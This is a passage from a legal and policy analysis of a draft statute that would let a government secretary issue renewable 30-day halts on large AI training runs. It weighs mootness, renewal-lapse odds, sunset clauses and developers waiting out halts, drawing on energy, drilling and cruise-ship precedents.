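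Under Draft B, the latest findings are ten days old. If they explain why inspection is not enough, the government has a much stronger case than under Draft A. If they don't, the rival can use an up-to-date document to show that the explanation is missing. The standard of review is the same as on day 5, but a judge would probably block an unexplained halt at this stage, at least for developers willing to accept inspection.

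The vote in Congress matters more here than the 30-day term. The coal plant order also had a short term, but the department had renewed it four times by July 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026). In its challenge, the Michigan Attorney General counted the May 2026 order as the fifth. Without the vote, Draft B could allow the same repeated renewals.

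Short orders also raise the problem of mootness, because they can expire before a court rules. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the coal plant more than a year after the first 90-day term had ended. That court recognizes an exception for disputes that can recur but end too quickly for judges to decide, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. The exception is less reliable when officials replace an order with a different one. The Interior Department issued a second drilling halt in July 2010, after a judge blocked the first in June, and the Fifth Circuit then declined in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* to decide whether the judge had been right. Draft B should provide that a lawsuit against one 30-day order automatically covers its renewals.

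The table shows what each choice in Draft B changes.

| Choice in Draft B | Answer it changes | When it starts to matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day term | Whether to block the order now, since the loss has a limit | Day 5 |
| Published findings | What evidence the secretary needs, and how to justify exemptions | Day 30 |
| Vote of Congress | Whether the statute authorizes a long halt | Day 180 |
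| Sunset clause | None, unless the statute expires during the halt | Year 5 |

None of these choices changes the standard of review, which depends on whether training is speech and whether Congress leaves these orders subject to the Administrative Procedure Act.

### The cost of short terms

The halt could also lapse by accident at each renewal. Suppose the danger lasts 360 days and each renewal has a 5 percent chance of failing. With 30-day terms, the halt needs 11 renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95 to the 11th power, or about 57 percent. With 90-day terms, it needs only three renewals, and the chance rises to about 86 percent.

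An advantage of short terms is that a halt can end sooner after the danger does. If the danger ends at a random point in a term and officials then let the order expire, the halt lasts, on average, half a term longer than necessary.

| Illustrative result | 30-day terms | 90-day terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewals needed for 360 days | 11 | 3 |
| Chance of a lapse | 43% | 14% |
| Average overrun after the danger ends | 15 days | 45 days |
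| Average days of danger without a halt, if nobody repairs a lapse | 84 | 26 |

On these numbers, short terms avoid 30 days of unnecessary halt but remove 58 days of protection. They are better only if a day of unnecessary halt does about twice as much harm as a day of unprotected danger.

The result depends heavily on the 5 percent failure rate, which is invented. If each renewal has only a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of a lapse falls to about 10 percent with 30-day terms and 3 percent with 90-day terms. The short terms then lose about 14 days of protection and still avoid 30 days of halt, so they look much better.

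The risk of a lapse probably also depends on who must renew the order. A secretary who wants to continue a halt will rarely miss a deadline, but Congress may well fail to vote. If each of the secretary's ten renewals has a 1 percent chance of failing and the vote on day 180 has a 20 percent chance, the total risk of a lapse is 28 percent. Without the vote, it would be under 10 percent. A drafter worried about accidental lapses should pay more attention to that vote than to the length of the terms. The statute could guarantee a vote in both houses before day 180 and extend the order for ten days if one house has approved it and the other hasn't yet voted.

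A brief lapse may do limited harm, because a developer that resumes training for a week has to stop again when Congress acts. But a developer whose run was nearly finished could complete it during the gap, and stopping later runs would not undo that.

### A permanent statute with temporary orders

A third option is to drop Draft B's sunset clause and keep everything else. Each halt would still end unless someone renewed it, but the power to order one would not expire.

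The case for the sunset clause is that AI changes quickly. A size limit that covers only the most dangerous runs today may cover ordinary ones in five years, and an expiry date would force Congress to revisit the limit. But Congress might let the statute expire during a quiet year, and then the secretary would have no clear power to act in the next incident. Officials in that position tend to stretch an older law, as the CDC did with evictions.

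The permanent version seems better because the sunset clause changes none of the answers at the four dates, and the other parts of Draft B already limit each halt. To address outdated definitions, Congress could require a new size limit every two years and keep the old one in force until the new one is ready. If Congress keeps the sunset clause, the statute should say whether a halt already under way continues after the expiry.

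### Waiting out a halt

One objection to any end date is that developers could wait for it. They could keep buying chips, preparing data and running experiments below the size limit. The day the halt ended, they could start a larger run than any it had stopped. In the meantime, they would have little reason to spend money on safety and good reason to lobby Congress against the vote on day 180.

This objection is strong against a fixed wait that ends regardless of what anyone does. It is weaker against Draft B, because the order can continue past day 30 and developers don't know how Congress will vote. It also applies to an open-ended halt, since a company can wait for a court ruling or a new president.

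The secretary can also make waiting less attractive by letting each developer resume as soon as it installs approved inspection tools. A company that complies on day 210 would then resume months before one that waits for the halt to expire. The secretary can't offer this on day 5, because the tools don't exist yet. But if the first six months were meant to give engineers time to build the tools, it doesn't much matter that developers spent those months waiting.

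A developer also cannot be sure that it will be able to restart when a halt ends. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, a drilling company sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana because permits were still stalled after both drilling bans ended, and the judge ruled in its favor. The CDC's no-sail order expired in October 2020, but by the following July the agency had approved only five of the 65 ships that sail from Florida, according to a state filing that SCOTUSblog describes.

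Delays like these discourage waiting and give companies a reason to leave. Some cruise lines threatened to leave the United States when they could not get clear terms for reopening, and Merryday counted that threat in Florida's favor when he weighed the harms. A developer with data centers abroad could make the same threat more easily, because it could move a training run there without moving any equipment.
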